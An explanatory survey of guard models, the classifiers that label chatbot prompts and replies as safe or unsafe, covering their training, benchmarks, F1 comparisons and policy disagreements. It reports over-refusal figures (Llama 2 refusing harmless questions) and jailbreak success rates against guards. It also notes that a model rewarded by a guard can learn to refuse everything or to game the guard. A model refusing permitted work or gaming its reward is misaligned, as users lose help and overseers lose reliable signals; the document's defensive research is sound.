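# Guard models: classifying prompts and responses for safety, and using the labels to train other models

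## What a guard model is and how its accuracy is measured

A guard model, which many developers call a guardrail model, is a classifier that labels the text going into and out of a language model as safe or unsafe. It is separate from the main model, which talks to the user and carries out tasks. The guard model takes the user's message, the main model's reply, or both, and outputs a verdict, often with the name of any rule the text breaks. These rules form a safety policy, which defines in writing what counts as unsafe and usually lists harm categories such as violence, self-harm or fraud. Researchers use "prompt classification" to mean labelling the user's message, and "response classification" to mean labelling the reply with the user's message as context.

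### Why developers add a second model

Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a recent guard model, gives this as the reason for moderation outside the main model.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measured how much an outside check helps. They gave Tulu-2, an open chat model, 2,000 harmful prompts in jailbreak form and 250 harmless prompts in the same style. On its own, Tulu-2 complied with 79.8% of the harmful ones. The researchers then let their guard, WildGuard, screen prompts and replies, and put a refusal in place of any reply where it found harm. Compliance fell to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0 to 0.4%. The choice of guard mattered a great deal: with Meta's Llama Guard 2 in the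 same position, 53.1% of the attacks still worked. (WildGuard had an advantage here, since its jailbreak training prompts came from the same generating method as the test prompts.)

Safety training did about as well as the guard. A version of Tulu-2 trained on similar jailbreaks complied with 2.3% of the harmful prompts without a guard and 0.7% with WildGuard. So a guard helps most when a developer cannot retrain the main model, but it can also further reduce harmful compliance in a model that has had safety training.

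Main models also refuse harmless requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, Meta's chat model at the time, 250 harmless questions containing alarming words. It refused 38% of them outright, including one about where to buy a can of coke. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, cut that to 14%. They concluded that system prompts change a model's refusals substantially but not consistently. A guard gives the developer a separate part to adjust or replace, although it can make the same mistake. As *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out, a guard that relies on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also block harmless users.

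A developer can put a guard in several places. An input guard checks the prompt before the main model answers, and blocking a prompt there saves the compute needed to generate a reply. An output guard checks the finished reply, which matters when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. However, the product may have to hold text back until the check is done, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops its own guards. A guard can also run while the main model is answering, so that the product can cut the reply off partway. Developers use some guards only outside the live product, to find toxic text in training data or to provide verdicts that serve as a score while training another model.

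### How a language model becomes a classifier

Most guards are language models themselves. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, which encodes information about the text so far. It uses that state to compute a probability for every token that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

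A guard uses the same machinery to answer a much narrower question. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a typical arrangement. The guard's input contains a rule, the text to check and a question about whether the text violates the rule. Software then compares the probabilities of two possible next tokens, "Yes" and "No". In the simplest setting the score is

P(unsafe) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

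If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The developer chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and the system flags any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more unsafe text but also flags more safe text by mistake. Some guards use a classification head instead of generating a word. This is a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into label probabilities.

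Developers usually make a guard by supervised fine-tuning. They show a general language model labelled examples and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the right label more probable. The training set can be surprisingly small. ShieldGemma's had 10,500 examples before its developers added variants to improve fairness between groups, and WildGuard's had 86,759.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't require a correct answer for the model to copy. A guard can supply the reward, for instance by giving 1 to an answer it labels safe and 0 to any other.

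### From toxicity filters to guard models

The forerunners of guard models moderated what people wrote to each other. Google's Perspective API, from 2017, scored online comments for toxicity. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described a classifier for traffic to OpenAI's own models. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on its users' prompts, which were usually much longer than the comments and encyclopedia text in those datasets.

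Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured that gap in *ToxicChat*. They collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, and labelled 7.10% of them toxic. On the test portion, Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic prompts at its recommended threshold, and OpenAI's classifier caught 11.7%. The prompts these tools flagged were usually toxic, but they missed most toxic prompts because social media users tend to state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions or give instructions, often in friendly words. On these prompts, training data mattered more than model size. A small classifier caught 37.2% of the toxic prompts after training on six older datasets combined, and 68.7% after training on ToxicChat.

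Guard models in the present sense date from December 2023, when *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fine-tuned version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size.) Inan and colleagues objected that existing moderation tools enforced one fixed policy and did not separate the risk posed by the user from the risk posed by the assistant. Llama Guard receives the policy as part of its input, and changing the input's wording switches it between classifying prompts and classifying responses. To train it to follow whatever policy it receives, they deleted the violated categories from the policy in some unsafe training examples and changed the labels to safe.

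WildGuard and ShieldGemma extended the design in 2024. WildGuard added training on jailbreaks and a third task, detecting refusals. Harm labels can't identify refusals because a helpful answer and a needless refusal can both be harmless, for example when a user asks how to kill a Python process. ShieldGemma came in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and produced a probability for each type of harm, while WildGuard gave only a yes-or-no answer. NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, released the same year, had one version that counted ambiguous content as harmful and another that counted it as harmless.

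The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. It comes in a generative variant that reads the complete text and a streaming variant that scores each token. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a slower guard that reasons through a policy before it gives a label, and recommends it where policies change quickly and delay matters less.

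Several 2026 releases are much smaller:

- Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. The developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, as Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains.
- Opir, by Stepanov and Smechov (2026), is a family of filters for real-time use, some with fewer than 100 million parameters.
- *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses Llama Guard 3 to train small classifiers that run without a graphics processor.

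HaloGuard 1.0 covers many languages, and *ExpGuard* (2026) deals with specialised domains. The comparison by Artificial Analysis also includes NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set holds 100 unsafe items and 100 safe ones, and a guard flags 85 of the unsafe items and 10 of the safe ones. Four numbers describe the result:

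- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 85 / 95 = 0.895.
- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags: 85 / 100 = 0.85.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags: 10 / 100 = 0.10.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.895 × 0.85 / (0.895 + 0.85) = 0.872.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so perfect recall cannot make up for poor precision. Even so, a guard that flagged all 200 items would get an F1 of 0.667 on this test, so a published score in the sixties may be less impressive than it looks.

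Plain accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, is less useful when unsafe items are rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.96% accurate on that category but catch no cases.

Guards with the same F1 can also differ in how many safe items they block. Another guard that flags 95 of the 100 unsafe items and 23 of the safe ones also has an F1 of 0.872, yet it blocks more than twice as many harmless messages. It might well suit a children's service, but probably not a creative writing tool. Any F1 score should therefore come with a false-positive rate or its complement, specificity (the share of safe items let through).

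The threshold also affects comparisons. *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal F1", meaning F1 at the best threshold for the test, and compares it with WildGuard's F1, which comes from a single fixed verdict. Some of ShieldGemma's lead may come from choosing the threshold this way.

### The public test sets

Most papers on guard models use the same few collections. The counts in the table below come from Rao and colleagues, except those for XSTest, which come from Röttger and colleagues.

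| Test set | What it contains | Items | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Prompts that real users typed into the Vicuna demonstration | 2,853 | 13% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Web text and model-written text, in eight harm categories | 1,680 | 31% |
| Aegis | Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, with a "needs caution" label for ambiguous cases | 359 | 65% |
| BeaverTails | Replies by the chatbot Alpaca-7B to provocative prompts, in 14 harm categories | 3,021 | 57% |
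| XSTest | 250 safe questions that look dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts | 450 | 44% |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic prompts, both direct requests and jailbreaks, with replies labelled for harm and refusal | about 1,700 | 46% |

These sets contain a far higher share of unsafe items than real traffic does. Besides the 0.04% for self-harm, Markov and colleagues found threatening hate in 0.017% of sampled prompts. The share is still high in newer tests such as *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also covers the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In that benchmark, 57% of the prompts are unsafe. A guard's precision will therefore be lower in real use than on a test.

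ToxicChat comes closest to ordinary use, but researchers use two versions of it. Rao and colleagues used only the hand-labelled prompts, which leaves out many that an automatic filter had passed as harmless. Artificial Analysis used 5,083 prompts, of which about 7% are toxic. The additional safe prompts give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm, so F1 scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. XSTest also has two versions. The original has only prompts, and Rao and colleagues later added model replies to test response classification.

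The labels are less reliable than a score with one decimal place suggests. Three people labelled each item in WildGuardTest, and the majority decided the label. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a reply was. WildGuard also has some advantage on this test, because its developers drew the test items from the same synthetic data as much of its training set.

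### What developers disagree about

One dispute is over when a guard should classify a response. A guard that reads the complete text has all the context, but a product that displays words as they are generated may already have shown the harmful part. A guard that scores each token can stop the response earlier, but with less context. Another dispute is over who should set the policy. The guard's builder can fix the harm categories in training or let the customer write them. Test sets also differ in what they count as harmful.

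Developers can use a guard's labels to train other models. If the guard finds toxic text in a training set, the developer can delete all of it, or keep some so that the model learns to recognise such text. If the guard's label is the reward in reinforcement learning, a model can get the maximum reward by refusing every request. Researchers have proposed rewards that also count helpfulness, but the model may still learn to give replies that the guard labels safe and a careful human reader would not.

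## Generative classifiers that judge the complete text

A generative classifier takes the complete text as input and generates its verdict in words. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen (the generative variant of Qwen3Guard) work this way.

A classifier that judges the complete text can take into account later sentences that change the meaning of earlier ones. A reply may open with a refusal and then give the instructions anyway. Another may quote a racist slogan to explain why it is false.

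The argument for having a guard write its verdict is that it can draw on what the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In that stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. Writing "Safe" or "Unsafe" after a passage is the same kind of task, so the guard can use whatever the model learned about crime, medicine or sarcasm. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, averaged an F1 of 77.4 out of 100 on the paper's safety tests with no guard training. Fine-tuning it on WildGuard's training data raised that to 83.2.

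A written verdict is also easy to extend. A developer can add a task by adding a line to the output format and some training examples, without adding a new layer to the model. The guard also runs on the same serving software as any chat model.

A classification head can also score a complete text, so a guard can judge the whole text without writing out its verdict. The Qwen team put such heads on the same family of models for its streaming variant, whose F1 on complete English prompts was less than two points below the generative variant's at every size. Writing out the verdict probably adds only a little accuracy, at least in English.

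### What Qwen3Guard-Gen reads and writes

The guard's input is one long instruction that describes the task, sets out the safety policy and its harm categories, includes the conversation, and specifies the answer format. When the task is to classify a response, the instruction also explains what counts as a refusal. The developer supplies only the conversation, and a template that comes with the model adds the rest. Qwen's announcement describes this template as optimised for safety classification.

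The policy has eight harm categories that apply to both prompts and responses: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics and copyright violation. A ninth, jailbreak, applies only to prompts.

The output is two or three short lines. In an example on Qwen's model card, a user asks how to make a bomb, and the guard writes `Safety: Unsafe` and `Categories: Violent`. For a reply in which the assistant declines to help, the guard writes `Safety: Safe`, `Categories: None` and `Refusal: Yes`. The safety label can also be "Controversial", for content on which reasonable policies differ. A few lines of code can extract these labels because their wording never varies.

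The refusal line detects refusals, as WildGuard's third task does, and does so about as well. On WildGuardTest, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen got an F1 of 90.2, against 88.6 for WildGuard. On XSTest, the scores were 94.6 and 93.3. Qwen3Guard-Gen found 98.4% of the refusals in WildGuardTest, but only 83.3% of the replies it marked as refusals were refusals. A developer who uses this line to count needless refusals will therefore get a figure that is somewhat too high.

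The category line is also mostly accurate, except for copyright. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes this exception to the rarity of such cases.

### How the Qwen team built the training data

The training set has more than 1.19 million examples, over 13 times as many as WildGuard's. About 59% are responses and 41% are prompts. Chinese makes up 27% of the data, English 22% and Korean 10%, and the rest is in many other languages. Some examples came from people, and the team generated the others with language models.

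To create prompts, the team divided its policy into fine-grained topics, collected a few seed prompts for each, and had language models write more like them. Without further guidance, a model tends to repeat the same few prompts, so the team also gave it keywords. For explosives, the team asked for prompts containing terms such as "TNT" or "black powder".

The team also wrote pairs of prompts that look alike but differ in safety, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. Without the safe prompt, a guard might learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of danger. The pairs address this problem in the data, and XSTest measures the same keyword problem in chat models.

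Unsafe responses were harder to get, because chat models with safety training rarely write them. The team therefore used base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to refuse. It also collected responses from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which write long working notes before they answer. These notes may contain harmful material even when the answer does not.

Several Qwen models then labelled the data by vote. The team used a small set of human-labelled examples to set up the voting, and reports an F1 above 0.9 against human labels. If precision and recall were both 0.9, one in ten "unsafe" labels would be wrong and the vote would miss one in ten unsafe items. The guard also learns any errors that the Qwen models share. The team machine-translated examples into 15 languages, then checked the translations with automatic tests, a language model and some manual review.

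The team changed the labels in two more steps before the final training. One added the controversial label to examples on which a stricter and a more permissive model disagreed. The other, label distillation, was meant to remove errors. The team split the data in half, trained models on one half and used them to correct the labels of the other, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher. On average, this raised the 4B guard's F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points on prompts and by 0.5 to 0.8 on responses. Scores on ToxicChat rose by as much as 3.3 points, but one XSTest score fell by 1.3.

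After all this preparation the training itself was ordinary supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3 chat models.

### Accuracy in English, Chinese and other languages

The report compares three sizes of Qwen3Guard-Gen with earlier guards. PolyGuard is a multilingual guard built on an earlier Qwen model, and NemoGuard is the report's short name for NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2. The table gives the average F1 over each group of test sets.

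| Guard | English prompts | English responses | Chinese prompts | Chinese responses | Multilingual prompts | Multilingual responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 90.0 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | 89.3 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 81.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 84.9 | 74.8 | 74.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.0 | 74.0 | 68.4 | 62.5 | 80.9 | 74.0 |
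| WildGuard 7B | 85.8 | 79.9 | 55.1 | 61.5 | 43.9 | 63.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 82.9 | 78.1 | 39.1 | 63.0 | 42.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 62.2 | 46.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | 44.1 | 56.5 | 41.7 | 53.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 70.0 | 65.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 61.4 | 50.4 |

Qwen3Guard-Gen has the highest score in every column, but it had an advantage over the other models because the Qwen team ran it in two modes and averaged the higher score from each test set. Strict mode counts controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. A developer has to pick one mode for real traffic, which has no labels to show which mode is more accurate.

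The report gives scores for both modes, so we can calculate an average for each. On English prompts, the 8B model averages 90.0 when the mode is switched between tests, but only 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode. Its lead depends on that switching, since both single-mode averages are below PolyGuard's 87.0 and only just above WildGuard's 85.8. The choice of mode matters much less on English responses, where the 8B model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, clearly ahead of WildGuard's 79.9 in either case.

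The smallest model has 0.6B parameters, less than a tenth as many as WildGuard, but according to the report it rivals or beats guards more than ten times its size. In a single mode it averages about 84.7 on English prompts, behind PolyGuard and WildGuard but ahead of NemoGuard. On English responses it scores 81.6 in strict mode, higher than every earlier guard in the table.

The Chinese averages include a test set that the Qwen team built on politically sensitive topics, a category in its own policy. On the prompts in that set, the 8B model scores 88.6 in strict mode, PolyGuard scores 48.3 and all the others score below 20. These scores largely measure which guards learned Qwen's category. Without that set, the 8B model's lead over PolyGuard on Chinese prompts shrinks from 17 points to about 5. Its lead on Chinese responses holds up better. On the other three sets, it averages 86, and the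 best earlier guard, WildGuard, averages 76.

In the multilingual tests, PolyGuard is the only close competitor on prompts, scoring six points above the 0.6B model and four below the 8B model. A guard can perform much worse in languages it wasn't trained on. On one multilingual set of prompts, WildGuard's F1 is 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic.

The Qwen team also tested the guards on human-labeled reasoning traces. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B scored 84.0, PolyGuard 81.1 and Llama Guard 4 only 59.3. The reasoning traces in Qwen3Guard's training data may well have helped it.

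### Reading the verdict from probabilities

A developer who wants a score instead of a one-word verdict can use ShieldGemma's method and compare the probabilities of the label tokens, which takes a single pass through the text. The guard can also write out its reasoning before giving the label, which takes longer but may help with difficult cases.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared classification with and without reasoning, using the same scoring method for both. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data that contains both rationales and labels. To classify without reasoning, they appended the opening of the answer to the prompt, up to the point where the label belongs, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". To classify with reasoning, they let the model finish its reasoning before reading the same probabilities.

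Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at the usual threshold of 0.5, the reasoning guard wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe items. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold until no more than 1% of safe items were flagged, the guard caught only 13.8% of the unsafe items with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without it.

This happens because, after several sentences of reasoning, the guard is nearly certain of its conclusion, whether or not it is right. In one example, the guard initially gave a harmless prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% by the end of the reasoning. Suppose 2% of safe items end up with a score of 0.99. To reduce false alarms to 1%, the developer has to set the threshold at 0.99 or above, and many unsafe items will then fall below it. Without reasoning, wrong verdicts tend to have middling scores, so raising the threshold removes them without missing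 as many unsafe items.

The exact figures at the 1% limit may be unreliable. XSTest has 446 replies, so the limit allows at most four false alarms, and a few wrong labels in the test set could determine where the threshold falls. Still, the same pattern appeared across several model families and in a second task, detecting made-up claims. Asking a model to state its confidence in words did not solve the problem, since this method caught nothing at the 1% limit on several test sets. Combining the scores from the two conditions recovered most of the benefits of both, but it still requires running the reasoning.

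### Guards that reason before the verdict

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether reasoning is worth the extra computation. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same data with and without reasoning. To produce the reasoning, they gave DeepSeek-R1 each conversation and its correct label and asked it to explain the label. They filtered out explanations that repeated themselves, rambled or mentioned that the answer was already known.

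| Training and use | Safety tests (F1) | Custom policies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning, all the data | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| Full reasoning, 500 examples | 82.8 | 86.4 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained both ways, used without reasoning | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained both ways, used with reasoning | 84.6 | 86.8 |

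Reasoning added about one point on ordinary safety tests and about three points when the test supplied a policy that the guard had not trained on. It also reduced the amount of training data needed, as training on 5,000 examples worked as well as training on the full set.

For the guard in the last two rows, half of the training examples included reasoning, and a marker in the prompt indicated whether to include it in the answer. On the ordinary tests, this guard was just as accurate when it skipped the reasoning. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on explanations, even if the guard doesn't write any when it classifies. Writing out the reasoning still helped with unfamiliar policies.

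The added time depends mainly on the length of the explanation. Full explanations averaged about 300 tokens and increased the time per item by 170.7%, from a baseline of 0.019 seconds on eight high-end graphics processors. One-sentence explanations of about 15 tokens increased it by 34.9%. For a fixed policy, using one sentence or no explanation seems sensible. All the tests were in English, and all the explanations came from one teacher model.

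In these experiments the guard copied another model's explanations. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, trained a guard by reinforcement learning instead, so that it had to find useful reasoning for itself. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 10,000 public examples that had labels but no explanations. Each answer that the model wrote consisted of reasoning followed by a verdict, and a simple rule set its reward:

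reward = α × format + (1 − α) × accuracy.

Format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 if the layout is right and the verdict matches the label. The constant α sets how much the layout counts.

The training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for all the answers to the same example. Suppose α = 0.1 and there are three answers. The first is correct and gets 1, the second has the right layout but the wrong verdict and gets 0.1, and the third breaks the layout and gets 0. Training makes the first answer more likely because its reward is above the average of 0.37, and makes the other two less likely because theirs are below it. The reward doesn't check the reasoning, so an answer with the right layout and verdict gets 1 even if its argument is poor.

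Reinforcement learning improved the model's classification of responses more than its classification of prompts. For responses, F1 rose from 37.4 to 81.6 on XSTest and from 71.7 to 83.2 on BeaverTails. For prompts, it rose from 66.8 to 72.8 on ToxicChat and from 75.8 to 76.4 on OpenAI Moderation. A version without reasoning scored lower on five of the six test sets but higher on OpenAI Moderation, at 78.0.

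The results against other guards were mixed. RSafe beat GuardReasoner, an earlier guard that writes a rationale before its labels, on four sets and lost on two. These scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. For example, Llama Guard 3 gets 89.0 on the SafeRLHF responses in Zheng and colleagues' comparison but 45.2 in the Qwen report, so the two evaluations probably used different samples or task setups.

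Zheng and colleagues also tested RSafe on WildGuardTest, which was not used in its training. RSafe and Llama Guard had the same overall F1 of 77.2, but RSafe did better than Llama Guard on jailbreaks (66.8 against 60.9) and worse on direct requests (84.5 against 87.2). When the researchers gave RSafe the test's own list of harm categories, its overall F1 rose to 82.3. This is evidence that the guard can follow a new list, but a developer will rarely have a list that fits future traffic so well. Zheng and colleagues likewise say that the method works only if users can specify what they want to guard against.

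Reinforcement learning did not always help. Sreedhar and colleagues also trained their guard with GRPO on examples it sometimes got wrong, and its overall score fell. Their guard had already learned from a strong teacher's explanations, whereas RSafe started as a general chat model and had much more room to improve.

### Cheaper reasoning

In 2026 several groups tried to keep the benefits of reasoning without the time it takes to write the reasoning out. Normally a model turns its internal state into a token, adds the token to the text and continues. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state, or something close to it, straight back in as the next input, so it does extra computation without writing any words.

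In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) built a guard called CoLaGuard on this principle. They first trained it to write a full rationale, then in later stages replaced the written steps one at a time until six latent steps stood in for the whole rationale. The 8B version matched GuardReasoner's average F1 of 83.8 and cut the time per query from 4,408 to 342 milliseconds. Llama Guard 3, which writes its label directly, took 111 milliseconds but averaged 75.6. When the researchers removed all six latent steps from the trained CoLaGuard, it still scored 80.9, keeping much of its accuracy without the reasoning, as in Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment.

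CoLaGuard gives no explanation that a person could check. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, small model that writes one on request, which takes about 245 milliseconds more. The guard sets its own number of latent steps, averaging fewer than two at the 8B size. Across three tasks (classifying prompts, responses and refusals), it averaged an F1 of 84.9 and took 57 milliseconds per item, compared with 84.0 and 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner.

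Liu and colleagues also retrained the same 8B model on labels alone, and it scored about two points lower than with latent reasoning, which supports the method. They then tested Qwen3Guard-Gen, which does no reasoning. Its 8B version averaged 84.5 in loose mode and 82.8 in strict mode, at 64 milliseconds. A direct guard with a large training set can therefore come within half a point of the best reasoning guard if the developer picks the right mode. Training runs also vary by about this much. With different random seeds, REALGUARD's score on prompts had a standard deviation of up to 0.9 points, about the size of Qwen's gain from label distillation.

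*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) also removes the step-by-step computation. The teacher model writes the strongest argument that a prompt is harmless, then the strongest argument that it is harmful, and then weighs the two. The guard, LR-GUARD, replaces this text with 32 learned placeholder tokens and processes them together in a single pass. It produced its full output 19.4 times faster than the teacher, in 0.5 seconds instead of 9.8, with similar accuracy.

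Islam and colleagues tested whether the placeholders affect the verdict by swapping in the internal states from a different prompt. States from a prompt with the opposite label generally made the guard less confident in the right answer, so the placeholders do have an effect. A second component can turn them back into readable text. This text does not prove why the guard reached its verdict, and Liu and colleagues found a case in which REALGUARD gave a fluent explanation for a wrong verdict.

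The speed-ups in these papers are not comparable because each paper uses its own baseline and hardware. GuardReasoner 8B took 4,408 milliseconds per item in Sai and colleagues' test and 792 in Liu and colleagues', which processed eight items at a time. LR-GUARD's speed-up over its teacher also depends on batching, and drops to 10.9 times when the hardware processes 50 prompts at once.

Training data made a bigger difference than any of these methods. LR-GUARD scored 83.7 on ToxicChat after training on ToxicChat, and about 70 after training on either of two other safety datasets. The teacher, which writes out its full reasoning, had nearly the same gap. A developer with a limited budget would probably gain more from labelling some of its own traffic than from adding a reasoning step.

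### Finished answers only

Faster reasoning shortens the wait for a verdict, but the guard still runs only after the reply is complete. The Qwen report says this makes monitoring during generation "almost impossible". A developer could rerun the guard every few words, but each run would process the whole conversation from the beginning.

The training data has the same limitation, because each of the 1.19 million examples has a label for the whole text and nothing marks where an unsafe response became unsafe. The Qwen team had to find that point before it could build a guard that can stop a reply partway.

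## Disagreement over what counts as unsafe

Every F1 score measures agreement with someone's labels, and the people who labelled the public test sets followed different safety policies. A guard can therefore do well on one set and badly on another without understanding either any better. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these F1 scores on two sets of prompts:

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation |
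|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 90.3 | 74.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 89.4 | 72.1 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.5 | 79.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 |

WildGuard scores 18 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on Aegis but 7 points lower on OpenAI Moderation. The ranking changes because WildGuard fits the Aegis labels well but flags many OpenAI Moderation prompts that are labeled safe, as the Qwen team's precision-recall plots show.

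The two Qwen3Guard-Gen rows come from the same model, and differ only in that strict mode also flags controversial items. Those extra flags raise F1 by 15 points on Aegis and lower it by 12 on OpenAI Moderation, so most of them are correct under Aegis's labels but incorrect under OpenAI Moderation's. A developer who tested on only one of these benchmarks could therefore find loose mode too lenient or strict mode too cautious, depending on which one they used.

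The conflict is greater for prompts than for responses. Switching modes changes the 8B model's F1 by more than 12 points on three of the seven English prompt sets. On the seven response sets, F1 changes by more than two points only on SafeRLHF, where it changes by six.

The Qwen team attributes the disagreement to test builders' different attitudes to risk. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a door lock without the key. The user could be a burglar, an apprentice locksmith or someone locked out of their own flat. Some builders would block the prompt in case the reply is harmful, an approach the team calls "prevent-at-source". Others would let it through and rely on the main model to answer responsibly, which the team calls "trust-but-verify". Judging a reply involves less guesswork, because a reader can see what help the model gave.

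Developers have proposed handling this disagreement with a third label for disputed content, a policy that the customer writes, or a score with an adjustable threshold.

### A third label

Qwen3Guard's controversial label leaves the treatment of disputed items to each developer. Few items in the training data originally carried it, whether people or models had written them, so the Qwen team created more from disagreements between models:

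1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A, one with a higher ratio of safe to unsafe examples than the other.
3. Run both models on B, and mark an item as controversial if their verdicts conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that no model labels data it has trained on.

The method works because the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples affects how readily a model flags text. In a preliminary experiment, the team doubled the safe examples in a balanced training set, and some borderline labels changed from unsafe to safe. The two models in step 2 therefore disagree mainly about borderline items.

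The report contradicts itself on which ratio produces the stricter model. It says that the strict model, which tends to predict "unsafe", had extra safe examples and the loose model had extra unsafe ones. But its earlier doubling experiment suggests that extra unsafe examples make a model stricter, as is usually the case with classifiers, so the report has probably swapped the two descriptions. This shouldn't affect the labels, because a conflict between the two models counts the same whichever one is stricter.

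A more serious limitation is that nobody with a different policy takes part. A controversial item is one on which two Qwen models disagree after training on data labelled under Qwen's own policy. That may or may not match the cases on which a school and a medical publisher would disagree. The team tested the label by training the 4B guard with and without it, before the label distillation step:

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | Average of seven prompt sets |
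|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controversial label | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| With the label, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| With the label, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |

On ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, loose mode gains about 10 points over the version without the label, and strict mode gains about 5 on Aegis. The label therefore captures a real difference between these test sets. But neither mode beats the ordinary two-label guard on average across all the prompt sets, according to our calculation from the report's scores. The benefit comes from choosing the right mode for each test set. On responses, strict mode raises the average from 82.2 to 83.1.

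Another limitation is that the experiment compared the third label with a guard that gives a fixed verdict, not with one whose threshold a developer can adjust. A two-label guard with a lower threshold for Aegis and a higher one for ToxicChat might have improved the results as much.

Qwen3Guard-Gen might well label the question about the lock "Controversial". A developer using strict mode would then block it, while one using loose mode would let it through. Because the guard also names a category, a developer could write code that treats categories differently, for example by allowing controversial questions about non-violent crime but blocking controversial sexual content.

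Qwen determines which items fall between safe and unsafe, and the developer can only choose whether to treat those items as safe or unsafe. A new rule about something Qwen classifies as safe would need a different kind of guard.

### A policy supplied at the time of use

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's policy along with the text to be classified, reasons about how the rules apply, and gives a verdict. As OpenAI points out, a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rules from thousands of labelled examples. When the policy changes, developers have to collect new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's examples include a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews, two categories that general lists of harms rarely cover.

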